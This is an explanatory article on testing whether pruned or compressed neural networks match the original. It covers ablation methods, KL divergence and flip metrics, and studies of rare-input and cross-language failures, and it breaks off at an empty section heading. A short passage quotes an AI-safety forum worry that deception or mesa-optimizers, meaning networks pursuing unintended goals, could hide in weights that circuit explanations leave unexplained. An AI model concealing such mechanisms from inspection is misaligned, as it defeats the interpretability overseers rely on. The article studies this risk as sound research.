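# Testing whether a pruned neural network behaves like the original on rare and unfamiliar inputs

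## What is a pruned network, and what would it mean for it to match the original?

Pruning removes parts of a neural network. A neural network is a large arithmetic formula that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, usually a list of probabilities over possible answers. The formula contains numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps over many examples to lower the loss, a score of how badly the outputs fit the right answers. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds later ones. The full network is the network before pruning, the pruned network is what remains afterwards, and the removed part is what was taken out.

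A mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of a network to keep. It has one entry for each removable part, and any part whose entry is zero is left out of the calculation. The parts may be single weights, whole neurons, whole layers, or connections, such as the path along which one component of a language model passes its output to a later component. Even a small network with a thousand weights has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible masks, which is too many to try, so every pruning method uses some shortcut to pick a good one.

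The simplest method is magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights by absolute value, perhaps 90% of the total, to zero. A weight near zero usually adds little to a neuron's sum, but its contribution also depends on the value it multiplies, which magnitude pruning ignores. Suppose a neuron computes 0.9*a* + 0.05*b*, where *a* and *b* are both close to 1 on ordinary inputs. Removing the small weight changes the sum from about 0.95 to about 0.90, which may have little effect on later layers. But if an unusual input raises *b* to 40 while *a* stays near 1, the full neuron computes about 2.9 and the pruned one still computes about 0.9.

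After pruning, engineers may retrain the remaining weights, which often recovers lost accuracy. But those weights may have learned to do what the removed part used to do. If so, good performance after retraining shows that a smaller network can do the task, but not that the full network was doing it without the removed part. Researchers who prune in order to understand a network therefore generally freeze the remaining weights and choose only the mask.

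### Pruning to save money and pruning to explain

People usually prune a network to reduce the memory and compute it needs, not to understand it. The *‘NN sparsity’ directory*, an online reading list on the subject, describes neural networks as having orders of magnitude more parameters than their tasks require, although the smaller networks that would suffice typically cannot be trained from scratch. An engineer who prunes to save memory and compute needs the smaller network to be useful, but can tolerate some disagreement with the original and welcomes it where the original was wrong.

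Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, uses pruning for a different purpose, which is to explain the original network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Features are directions in the space of neuron activations that correspond to something like a curve or a dog's head. Researchers now commonly use "circuit" for a subset of components that they claim carries out one task when everything else is switched off. A circuit in this sense is a pruned network that stands in for the full one. If the two disagree on some input, the explanation is incomplete for that input, even if the pruned network's answer is better.

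For example, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a circuit that closes quotation marks. The model stores single quotes in one internal channel and double quotes in another. A later step produces one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. An attention operation, which moves information between positions in a text, then skips back to the opening mark and copies its type to the end, and the model predicts the matching closing mark. OpenAI calls the circuit's connections sufficient, because the circuit still works with the rest of the model removed, and necessary, because the model fails when they are deleted.

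Both claims apply only to the task on which the researchers tested the circuit. Suppose the full network had a separate mechanism, outside the circuit, for handling apostrophes inside quoted phrases, and no test prompt contained such an apostrophe. The circuit would still be sufficient and necessary on every test prompt, but the pruned network would fail when a quoted phrase contained an apostrophe.

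### The unexplained five per cent

Olah and colleagues acknowledged gaps of this kind in their own work. Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and they gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves at particular angles. Some arguments were based on observation. For example, the images that most excite the neurons contain curves at the expected angle. Others were based on the weights, in which the researchers found a procedure for assembling a curve from smaller curves and lines. They also set the weights by hand to implement that procedure, and the handmade version mimicked the original detectors to a significant degree. But they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and conceded that the seven arguments do not fully rule out rare cases in which a curve detector also fires for something else.

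One neuron in the same network is a reason to take that concession seriously. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher who examined it only on photographs of cats would produce a tidy account that left out its response to cars.

Hubinger, in a post also titled *Zoom In*, recommended the article to readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. A commenter on that post stated the worry in the form that concerns pruning. Researchers might become very good at telling stories about what 95% of a network's weights do, the commenter wrote, while something important lay hidden in the remaining 5%. The commenter's examples were deception and mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a trained network that themselves search for ways to reach some goal, possibly one its developers never intended.

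One reply proposed a test. If researchers really understand the algorithms in the 95%, they could reimplement them independently, which would give a fully transparent program, and then ask how much performance they lose by discarding the rest. A large loss would count against the whole circuits method. The person who proposed this did not claim that it would remove every safety concern. Another commenter hoped to shrink the remainder. Once researchers know what causes circuits to form, they could "regularise for interpretability", that is, add a term to the training objective that rewards understandable structure, and so raise the "rookie 95% number" to 99.9%. At that point one could believe that pruning the rest was no great matter. (The thread also divided over whether anything important could stay hidden in the remainder without deliberate concealment.)

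The second proposal would leave much less to check, but the percentages count weights and don't measure behaviour. In a network with a billion weights, 0.1% is still a million weights, which is plenty for a mechanism that acts on one input in a hundred thousand. Measuring the performance lost by discarding them does test behaviour, but performance is usually an average, which such a rare input barely affects. To find out whether the removed part was unimportant, we therefore have to compare the two networks' outputs, and that comparison needs some definitions.

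### What takes the place of the removed part

Setting a weight to zero deletes a term from a sum. Switching off a whole component, which researchers call ablation, requires choosing a value to replace its output, because later layers still take that output as input. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference collection of inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, holding every node outside the circuit at its mean activation. Resample ablation replaces the output with the one the component produced on a different input, usually drawn at random.

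Each choice has a drawback. A component may never output zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero can make later layers fail only because they receive values outside their usual range. The mean depends on the reference collection. If every input in it comes from the task under study, the mean may carry information about the task, and some of the performance attributed to the circuit will come from that constant. Resampling keeps each replacement individually realistic, but it makes the pruned network random, so the same input can give different outputs on different draws. A claim that a circuit "matches" the full network is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ablation produced the pruned network.

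Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can all make a neuron that is active only on rare inputs look idle on average. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and 10 on the last one, so its mean is 0.01. On the 999 ordinary inputs, zero ablation changes nothing, mean ablation changes the output by 0.01, and resampling nearly always replaces a 0 with another 0. On the remaining input, all three remove essentially the whole signal, unless resampling happens to draw that same input.

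Ablating many components together can also give misleading results. A commenter on *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that in a very large graph of components, zero or mean ablation can yield almost any desired result with very few nodes left, because one can choose a set of important components whose effects cancel. If component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and component B subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so A and B appear not to matter. But on an input where A adds 3 and B does nothing, the pruned network's score will be 3 too low. The commenter suggests ablating at random instead of completely, so that A is sometimes removed while B stays and the effect of each becomes visible.

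### Measuring disagreement on one input

Suppose a language model receives the text "The capital of Australia is" and only three cities are possible continuations. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each city here counts as one token. The table gives the probabilities from the full network and from two pruned networks, A and B.

| | Full network | Pruned network A | Pruned network B |
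|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence from the full network, in nats | – | 0.022 | 0.227 |
| Total variation from the full network | – | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Flip? | – | yes | no |

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the full network's probabilities to the pruned network's, weighted by the full network's. If the full network gives a token probability *p* and the pruned network gives it *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. For A this is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.112 − 0.089 + 0, which is about 0.022. The unit is the nat, the equivalent of the bit for natural logarithms. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if the pruned network gives probability zero to a token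 to which the full network gives a nonzero probability.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. For A, that is half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.10. Total variation always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two networks give to any one set of outputs. It can never exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence on an input guarantees a small total variation on that input.

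A flip is a case in which the pruned network's top-ranked output differs from the original's, and the flip rate is the share of such cases in a test. Network A's top answer is Sydney, so it flips, but network B does not.

KL divergence and flips rank the two pruned networks in opposite orders. A is ten times closer to the full network by KL divergence, but A changes the top answer and B does not. Counting flips picks up small changes when two answers are nearly tied, and misses large shifts that leave the top answer in place. The loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, is 0.69 for the full network, 0.92 for A and 0.22 for B, where lower is better. An engineer who prunes a network to make it cheaper to run would be happy with B. But B is a poor substitute for someone who wants to explain the full network, because the full network was close to undecided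 between Canberra and Sydney and B is not.

The direction of the KL divergence matters too, because the divergence as defined above weights each output by the full network's probability. Suppose the full network gives some output a probability of 0.001, and the pruned network raises it to 0.1 and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The divergence is then about 0.10 nats, but it would be about 0.37 nats with the two networks swapped. The usual definition therefore gives a relatively small penalty when a pruned network begins to produce something the full network almost never produced, which is a drawback if the removed part served to suppress that output.

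### Three standards of matching

All of this concerns a single input. To say that two networks match, we have to combine the results from many inputs and choose a tolerance, because a network pruned enough to be useful is unlikely to equal the original exactly. The choice of tolerance can determine whether the networks count as matching. *Dmitry's Koan*, a post, argues that nobody interprets a neural network as such, only a network at a given scale of precision. In its extreme example, statistics on sequences of up to three or four tokens could be said to explain almost all of the loss of a model with 80 billion parameters, so they would count as matching the model at a loose enough tolerance.

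D(x) denotes the divergence between the two networks on an input x, under whichever measure is chosen, and ε denotes the tolerance. The weakest of the usual standards requires only that the mean of D(x) over the test distribution, from which the test inputs are drawn, not exceed ε. A stricter standard allows D(x) to exceed ε on at most a small share δ of inputs, such as one in a thousand. The strictest requires D(x) to stay within ε on every input in a stated set S. The largest value of D(x) over S is the worst-case divergence.

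Suppose a pruned network is tested on 100,000 prompts. The KL divergence is 0.001 nats on 99,990 of them and 5 nats on the other ten. A divergence of 5 nats results when the full network is certain of a token to which the pruned network gives a probability of about 0.7%. The mean divergence is 0.0015 nats, so the pruned network passes on average if the tolerance is 0.01. It also passes the standard that exempts one input in a thousand, since only one in ten thousand exceeds the tolerance. It fails the standard that requires every input to be within the tolerance, because the ten prompts exceed it by a factor of 500. The exempting standard doesn't limit how large the divergence can be on exempted inputs, so the network would still pass it if the ten prompts diverged by 50 nats each.

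Requiring a pruned network to match the original on "every input" has no definite meaning until someone specifies S, the set of inputs that count. If S is the file of 100,000 prompts, a computer can check all of them, but the result doesn't show whether the networks match on any other prompt. If S is every text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has roughly 10 to the power of 94 members, far too many to test. If S has no limits at all, matching becomes close to impossible. In the neuron that computes 0.9*a* + 0.05*b*, deleting the small weight can change the output by any amount if *b* is unlimited, though the values of *b* that cause large changes may not correspond to any picture or sentence that anyone would supply. Too wide a set therefore rules out nearly all pruning, including pruning that does no harm, while a network can pass on too narrow a set despite serious faults on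 inputs just outside it.

The choice of S also determines whether unfamiliar inputs count. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in the data used to train, prune or compare the networks. If such inputs never occur in the test distribution, they affect neither the mean over that distribution nor the share of inputs that exceed the tolerance, however badly the networks disagree on them. Researchers who care about those inputs have to change the distribution or include them in S, and both options require some description of inputs they have not yet seen.

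## How different can two networks be when their average loss is the same?

Average loss measures how far each network's predictions are from the data, without comparing the networks directly. Two networks with the same average loss can therefore make very different predictions, much as two towns can each be 50 kilometres from a third and 100 kilometres from each other.

To see how much room this leaves, treat the data as a probability distribution too, which assigns each input some spread of right answers. KL(P, Q) here means the KL divergence between distributions P and Q with the log-ratio weighted by P. A network's average loss is the entropy of the data plus KL(data, network). The entropy is the part of the loss that no network can avoid, because the right answer itself varies. It is the same for both networks, so it cancels when we subtract one loss from the other:

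loss of pruned − loss of full = KL(data, pruned) − KL(data, full)

The divergence between the two networks, KL(full, pruned), does not appear in this equation. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin. The full network gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the pruned network gives it 0.4. Each has an average loss of 0.714 nats, so the gap is zero. But KL(full, pruned) is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6), or 0.081 nats, and the networks predict opposite sides on every toss.

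Equal loss does limit how much two networks can disagree when both are close to the data. Let ε be the excess loss, the amount by which each network's loss exceeds the entropy. Each network's total variation from the data is at most the square root of ε/2, so the total variation between the networks is at most twice that. For the coin, ε is 0.020 nats and the limit is 0.202, just above the actual value of 0.20. If ε is 0.5 nats, the limit is 1, which total variation can never exceed anyway. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs or ordinary text precisely, so nobody knows how tight the limit is for them.

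The loss gap is the average, over the data, of ln(full/pruned), where full and pruned are the probabilities the two networks give the right answer. KL(full, pruned) averages the same log-ratio over all the answers, weighted by the full network's probabilities. If pruning shifted the log-probabilities at random, without regard to which answer was right, the loss gap would equal the KL divergence in expectation. For two networks to disagree and still have equal loss, the pruned one must raise the probability of the right answer on some inputs to offset lowering it on others. Retraining after pruning can produce such improvements. So can choosing a mask for its low loss, because the benefit of removing a part that hurt on some inputs can offset the harm of removing a part that helped on others.

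### One failure in a million inputs

If the average losses differ slightly, the pruned network can do much worse on rare inputs without doing better on others. Suppose the two networks agree exactly except on one input in a million, where the full network is certain of the right answer and the pruned network gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. On that input, the divergence and the increase in loss are both 10 nats. Averaged over all inputs, each is 0.00001 nats.

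An engineer would not notice a change of that size, because validation loss is estimated from a finite sample. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-token loss divided by the square root of the number of tokens. If we assume a standard deviation of 2 nats and 10 million independent tokens, the standard error is about 0.0006 nats, roughly 60 times the effect of the failure. Reducing the standard error to 0.00001 nats would take 40 billion tokens, and more in practice, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

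Running both networks on the same tokens reduces the noise in the measured difference in loss, because a token that is hard for one network is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, the standard error of its mean over 10 million tokens is about 0.00003 nats, still three times the effect of 0.00001 nats. Even a perfect measurement of the mean could not distinguish a large difference on rare inputs from a harmless difference of 0.00001 nats on every input.

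### Images that pruned networks classify differently

Early evidence that trained networks differ in this way came from image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several levels of magnitude pruning, all from random starting weights. They removed weights gradually during training. The main dataset was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

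Two separately trained networks will disagree on some images by chance, whether or not they are pruned. Hooker and colleagues therefore compared a group of pruned networks with a group of unpruned ones. For each image, they found each group's modal label, the class its networks predicted most often. They called the image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if the two groups' modal labels differed. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so a PIE may be an image that the pruned networks get right and the unpruned ones get wrong.

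| Change to the ImageNet networks | Accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

At 90% pruning, PIEs made up about 10% of the test images, while accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. The 1,819 PIEs at 30% pruning are harder to interpret, because rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16, which removes none of them and barely changes accuracy, produced even more. Many of the 1,819 may therefore be images on which the vote within each group was close enough for chance to decide it. Chance of that kind would not explain the rise to 5,136 PIEs at 90%.

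The clearest example of labels changing while accuracy stays nearly the same comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the networks classified as blond or not blond. Networks with half their weights removed were 94.81% accurate, compared with 94.73% for the unpruned networks, yet 638 portraits, about 3% of the test set, were PIEs.

Hooker and colleagues measured each class's recall, the share of its images that a network labels correctly, and tested whether it had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. At their significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass by chance. The 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, but the 637 at 90% are strong evidence. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost. The average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated in certain classes.

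In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked whether the classes that lose accuracy after pruning are the ones the network already handled badly. They compared each network with its own pruned and retrained version, on datasets with equal numbers of images per class. Heavy pruning widened the relative gap between strong and weak classes. Moderate pruning could narrow it, so a pruned network may also differ from the original by performing more evenly across classes.

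The PIEs were hard even for unpruned networks, which scored about 77% on the whole ImageNet test set but 40% on the PIEs found at 90% pruning and 26% on those found at 30% pruning. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which. The raters judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of PIEs and 9% of other images. They found several objects in 59% of PIEs and 40% of other images, and said that 44% of PIEs and 9% of other images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab. Blurred and otherwise corrupted images were about equally common in both groups.

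Many PIEs are photographs whose correct label is debatable, and an engineer may not care whether a network labels a picture of a canoe and a paddle "canoe" or "paddle". Even so, pruning changed how the network chose between the two labels.

### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Two models can have the same accuracy even if they answer different questions correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of language models, sorts questions into four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is right. The models' accuracies are equal whenever the last two groups are the same size. If two models each score 75%, the share of questions that only one of them answers correctly could be anywhere from zero to half.

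Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured how often this happens. They counted an answer as flipped if it changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not if it changed from one wrong answer to another. Most of their models were quantised, meaning the weights were stored with fewer bits but none were removed. On MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions, an 8-bit version of the Yi-6B chat model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 3.6% of the answers flipped.

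In their figures, a 4-bit version of the Llama 2 70B chat model gave a different answer than the original on about 80 of every 1,000 MMLU questions, though its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. It lost about 32 right answers, corrected about 24 wrong ones, and replaced about 24 wrong answers with different wrong answers.

Compression can correct about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. In the original 70B model, the margin averaged 0.76 on correct answers and 0.43 on incorrect ones, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more easily. The 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became correct.

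Dutta and colleagues plotted curves for pruned models on a smaller set of tests. When they dropped the last layers of a Llama 2 13B model one after another, MMLU accuracy barely moved at first, while flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers dropped. Wanda, a method that removes weights according to their size and the size of the inputs they multiply, produced a similar pattern. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns from a model's weight matrices, also caused substantial flips at low levels of pruning.

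Dutta and colleagues' argument is weaker when they extend it to average loss. They added random noise to a model's log-probabilities and found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, stayed at 5.70 even when the KL divergence reached 5.67 nats. But once the noisy probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, as they must be, noise unrelated to the right answer raises the expected loss by an amount equal to the expected KL divergence. The constant perplexity therefore suggests that they omitted the rescaling. They offer the noise only as an analogy for compression.

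*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) later found flips at equal accuracy on a larger scale, using 1,707 comparisons between quantised models and their originals collected from public records. In the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Many of the tests were small, which makes exact ties in accuracy more likely by chance.

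Singh also calculated how many items a test needs to show that two accuracies are close. If the true accuracies are equal and a share *p* of items changes between right and wrong, the test needs about 6.2 · *p*/*m*² items for an 80% chance of certifying that the accuracies lie within *m* of each other. At the median *p* of 12% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 1,855 items. So even flips that cancel out in the accuracy gap make the gap more uncertain.

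### When changed answers are harmless

Some flips mean very little. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) reports that 16-bit arithmetic left the two leading tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of the steps in its tests. The smallest disturbance can break such a tie. Restarting a model or changing how many inputs it processes together can also flip answers, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that subtracts these background flips before attributing the rest to compression.

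A second defence is that corrections make up for new errors. This is a good reply for an engineer whose application closely resembles the benchmark, and Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may then be enough. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not lead to visible harm.

The reply is less convincing when the application differs from the benchmark. When a model writes a long answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change everything after it. Dutta and colleagues looked for this effect with 80 two-part questions, which GPT-4 graded out of ten. The Llama 2 70B chat model scored 7.43, and its 4-bit version scored 7.02. But the 4-bit version of the 13B model scored 0.29 higher than its original, which they attribute to noise in the grading. The 70B model's drop of 0.41 is therefore only modest evidence of harm.

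Pruned networks with similar flip rates can also differ widely in accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both had a divergence of 0.10 nats from the original and nearly the same flip rate, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

When a pruned network is used to explain the original, correcting one of the original's mistakes counts as an error too. Suppose the full network gets a sum wrong because one component interferes, and a circuit for addition gets it right because it leaves that component out. A researcher would need to find that component to explain the mistake. In Singh's extreme case, the two models have the same accuracy, but someone using the second to explain the first would make 68 wrong predictions out of 198.

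Disagreements are more excusable when the full network was close to undecided, provided the circuit is also close to undecided. But a removed part may tip close decisions in a consistent direction. For example, it might add a slight preference for the first option in a multiple-choice question. This would change the answer only in near-ties, and accuracy would stay the same if the first option were right in half of those. Studying the circuit would then not reveal that the full network favours the first option.

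## What does a small KL divergence over a broad set of inputs show?

Average loss can hide disagreement between the original and pruned networks because improvements on some inputs offset damage on others. The KL divergence between the two networks is never negative, so every position where their predictions differ adds to the mean, whichever network was right.

An evaluator measures the KL divergence between the original and pruned versions of a language model on a chosen collection of texts. At each position in a text, both networks receive the same preceding tokens, called the prefix, and each returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The evaluator computes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, then averages over all positions in all the texts. If a text begins "The treaty ended the war", the evaluator compares the predictions after "The", after "The treaty"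 and so on. The next prefix always comes from the text, even if both networks predicted something else. This procedure, known as teacher forcing, takes little compute because a network can return its predictions for every position in a text in one pass.

Evaluators measure KL divergence on different kinds of text. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia articles in 512-token stretches. Almeida Felicio used both human-written text and text that the full network had produced by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). That study kept the full network's 64 most probable tokens at each position and pooled the rest into one. Pooling can only understate disagreement, as *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) notes for total variation. In Almeida Felicio's study, using the full vocabulary raised KL divergences by a median of only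 0.3%.

The usual direction is KL(full, pruned). Almeida Felicio chose it to study how compression changes the full network's decisions. The opposite direction, KL(pruned, full), is useful when the pruned network generates its own text.

### What a mean of 0.02 nats guarantees

Suppose the mean divergence is 0.02 nats. Then at most 2% of positions can have a divergence of 1 nat or more. If 3% did, the mean would be at least 0.03 nats, because divergence is never negative. In general, the share of positions with a divergence of *t* or more is at most the mean divided by *t* (Markov's inequality), so at most 0.2% of positions can reach 10 nats.

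How much divergence at two per cent of positions matters depends on where those positions fall. In texts of 500 tokens, it could mean ten divergent tokens in every text, or one text in fifty that diverges from beginning to end. The mean KL divergence is the same in both cases, but an evaluator would expect the second pattern if the removed part handled one particular kind of text.

The mean KL divergence also limits the mean total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, used in the first section, total variation at each position is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so a mean KL divergence of 0.02 means the mean total variation is at most the square root of 0.02/2, or 0.1.

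Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound for outputs that the full network almost never produces. At a position with a divergence of 0.02 nats, it allows the probability of such an output to rise from 0.0001 in the full network to about 0.1 in the pruned one. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives tighter versions for small probabilities and notes that a numerical solution is tighter still. The numerical limit here is about 0.02, so the pruned network could produce an output once in 50 samples that the full network would produce once in 10,000.

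These limits hold exactly for the positions the evaluator measured, but for other texts from the same source they are only as reliable as the sample, which can easily miss rare positions with very high divergence.

### When the pruned network writes its own text

A language model generates text by adding each token to its own prefix, so the divergences at single positions accumulate. If the full network generated the test texts by sampling from its own probabilities, the KL divergence between the two networks' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. At 0.02 nats per token, the sum is 0.2 nats for 10 tokens, 2 nats for 100 and 10 nats for 500.

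If the KL divergence averages 0.02 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between the two models' distributions over 10-token texts to 0.32. For 100 tokens the limit is 1, which total variation can never exceed anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter when the total KL divergence is above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). It limits total variation to the square root of 1 − e^(−KL), which is 0.93 for 100 tokens and 0.99998 for 500. A mean of 0.02 nats per token therefore guarantees almost nothing about a whole answer several hundred tokens long.

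Teacher forcing can find where two greedy generations first differ. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) proposed letting the full network write a completion, running the compressed network over it in one pass, and finding the first position where the compressed network's top token differs. Before that position, the two networks would have written identical text. If the top token differed at 1% of positions, independently of one another, about 63% of 100-token completions would contain at least one difference. But after the first difference, teacher forcing keeps feeding the compressed network the full network's text, whereas in use the compressed network would continue from its own token.

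Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, found severe failures of this kind. They compressed three small language models to fewer than three bits per weight, then trained them to match the originals under teacher forcing. The compressed models retained an average of 86% of the originals' performance on nine question-answering tests that required no generation, but only 27% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that require long solutions. One compressed model ended 70% of its MATH-500 answers in a repeating phrase, compared with 12% for its original, and 95% of the compressed model's answers reached the length limit.

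Further training on the compressed model's own output cut the share of repeating answers to 17%. That training also rewarded correct solutions, so the change of prefixes may not account for all of the improvement. The models were also badly damaged before any retraining, scoring zero on every test that required generation. The experiment therefore shows that teacher-forced training can leave a model unable to finish a long answer, but not that a pruned network with a divergence of 0.02 nats would fall into loops.

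Pruned models can fail to generate answers that they still pick correctly in multiple-choice questions. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the Wanda method to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a language model. They took questions that the original model answered correctly in both free generation and multiple choice. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer generated the right answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, it wrote "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427". In such cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped to third or fourth place, so greedy decoding produced a different answer.

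An evaluator can sample text from the pruned network and measure the divergence between the two networks on prefixes of that text. Chen and colleagues used KL(pruned, full) for this purpose in training. It can be estimated from the pruned network's samples, and it heavily penalises the pruned network for favouring continuations that have low probability under the full network.

*DistillLens* (2026) describes a way to measure how much error a compressed network's own prefixes add to the error already present under teacher forcing. The evaluator sums the divergence over *l* tokens on the compressed network's prefixes to get *R*, and averages the divergence per token on the original's prefixes to get *e*. The excess error is (*R* − *le*)/*le*. If *e* is 0.02 nats, *l* is 100 and *R* is 5 nats, the divergence is 2.5 times the 2 nats expected from teacher forcing, an excess of 150%.

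### Kinds of text that are rare in the mixture

A broad collection of texts covers many kinds of text, but most kinds make up only a small share of it. If one kind makes up a share *s* of the positions, it contributes *s* times its own mean divergence to the overall mean, so its own mean can be as high as the overall mean divided by *s*. For example, if the overall mean is 0.02 nats, a kind of text that makes up 1% of the positions could have a mean divergence of 2 nats.

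In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) pruned four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. They ran each model on a sample of text, known as calibration text, and removed the experts that contributed least. When they used English calibration text and removed a quarter of the experts, reading comprehension accuracy fell by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One model still had 93.3% accuracy in English, but its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

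English makes up 42.6% of a recent archive of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, and Lithuanian makes up 0.17%. The table shows what KL divergences on individual languages would be consistent with an overall mean of 0.02 nats if an evaluator drew the test texts in those proportions.

| Kind of text | Share of positions | Highest possible mean divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.6% | 0.05 |
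| Any kind with a 1% share | 1% | 2 |
| Lithuanian | 0.17% | 12 |
| Any kind absent from the mixture | 0 | no limit |

The models need about twice as many tokens for a Lithuanian sentence as for its English translation, so Lithuanian might fill a larger share of positions. But even at twice the share, the divergence on Lithuanian could be as high as 6 nats. Rasymas and Kvedaras prevented most of the damage without retraining the models. When they used Lithuanian text instead to choose the experts, the average gap between the two languages' losses shrank from 23.5 points to 3.0, and English comprehension did not drop significantly in any model.

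The same reasoning applies to any change of distribution. Suppose no input is more than *R* times as likely under the new distribution as under the test distribution. Then each input contributes at most *R* times as much to the new mean KL divergence as to the old one, so the new mean is at most *R* times the old. For a kind of text that makes up 1% of the test distribution, *R* is at most 100, which again gives a limit of 2 nats.

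Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, proved a family of bounds of this type, with the largest ratio as the extreme case. Another bound in the family uses *d*, the average ratio over the new distribution, and limits the new mean to √(*d* × old mean × *M*), where *M* is the measure's largest possible value. KL divergence has no such maximum, but total variation never exceeds 1. If the old mean total variation is 0.01 and *d* is 4, the new mean is at most 0.2, even if a few inputs have become 1,000 times more common. The bound based on the largest ratio would be 10, which tells us nothing about a quantity that can't exceed 1.

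These bounds can be improved only slightly. Mansour and colleagues constructed new distributions that come close to the limit by moving probability onto the inputs where two functions disagree. To prove a stronger bound, an evaluator would need to know where the functions disagree, or at least that the new distribution does not make those inputs more likely.

For inputs absent from the mixture, *R* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Agreement on familiar inputs may well carry over to somewhat unfamiliar ones because the two networks share weights, but this is an empirical expectation, and the Lithuanian results show that it can fail badly. *R* is also unknown for most real changes of distribution, because nobody can calculate the probability of a particular document on the web. The bound is therefore useful mainly for mixtures that an evaluator has assembled in known proportions.

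An evaluator who knows the shares can report a separate mean for each kind of text, which replaces a limit of 2 nats with a measurement. This doesn't help with groups that nobody has thought to label. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) uses a measure that covers those groups too. For example, if a group makes up at least 1% of the inputs, its mean can't exceed the average over the worst 1% of inputs, whether or not the group is labelled.

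### From divergence to changed answers

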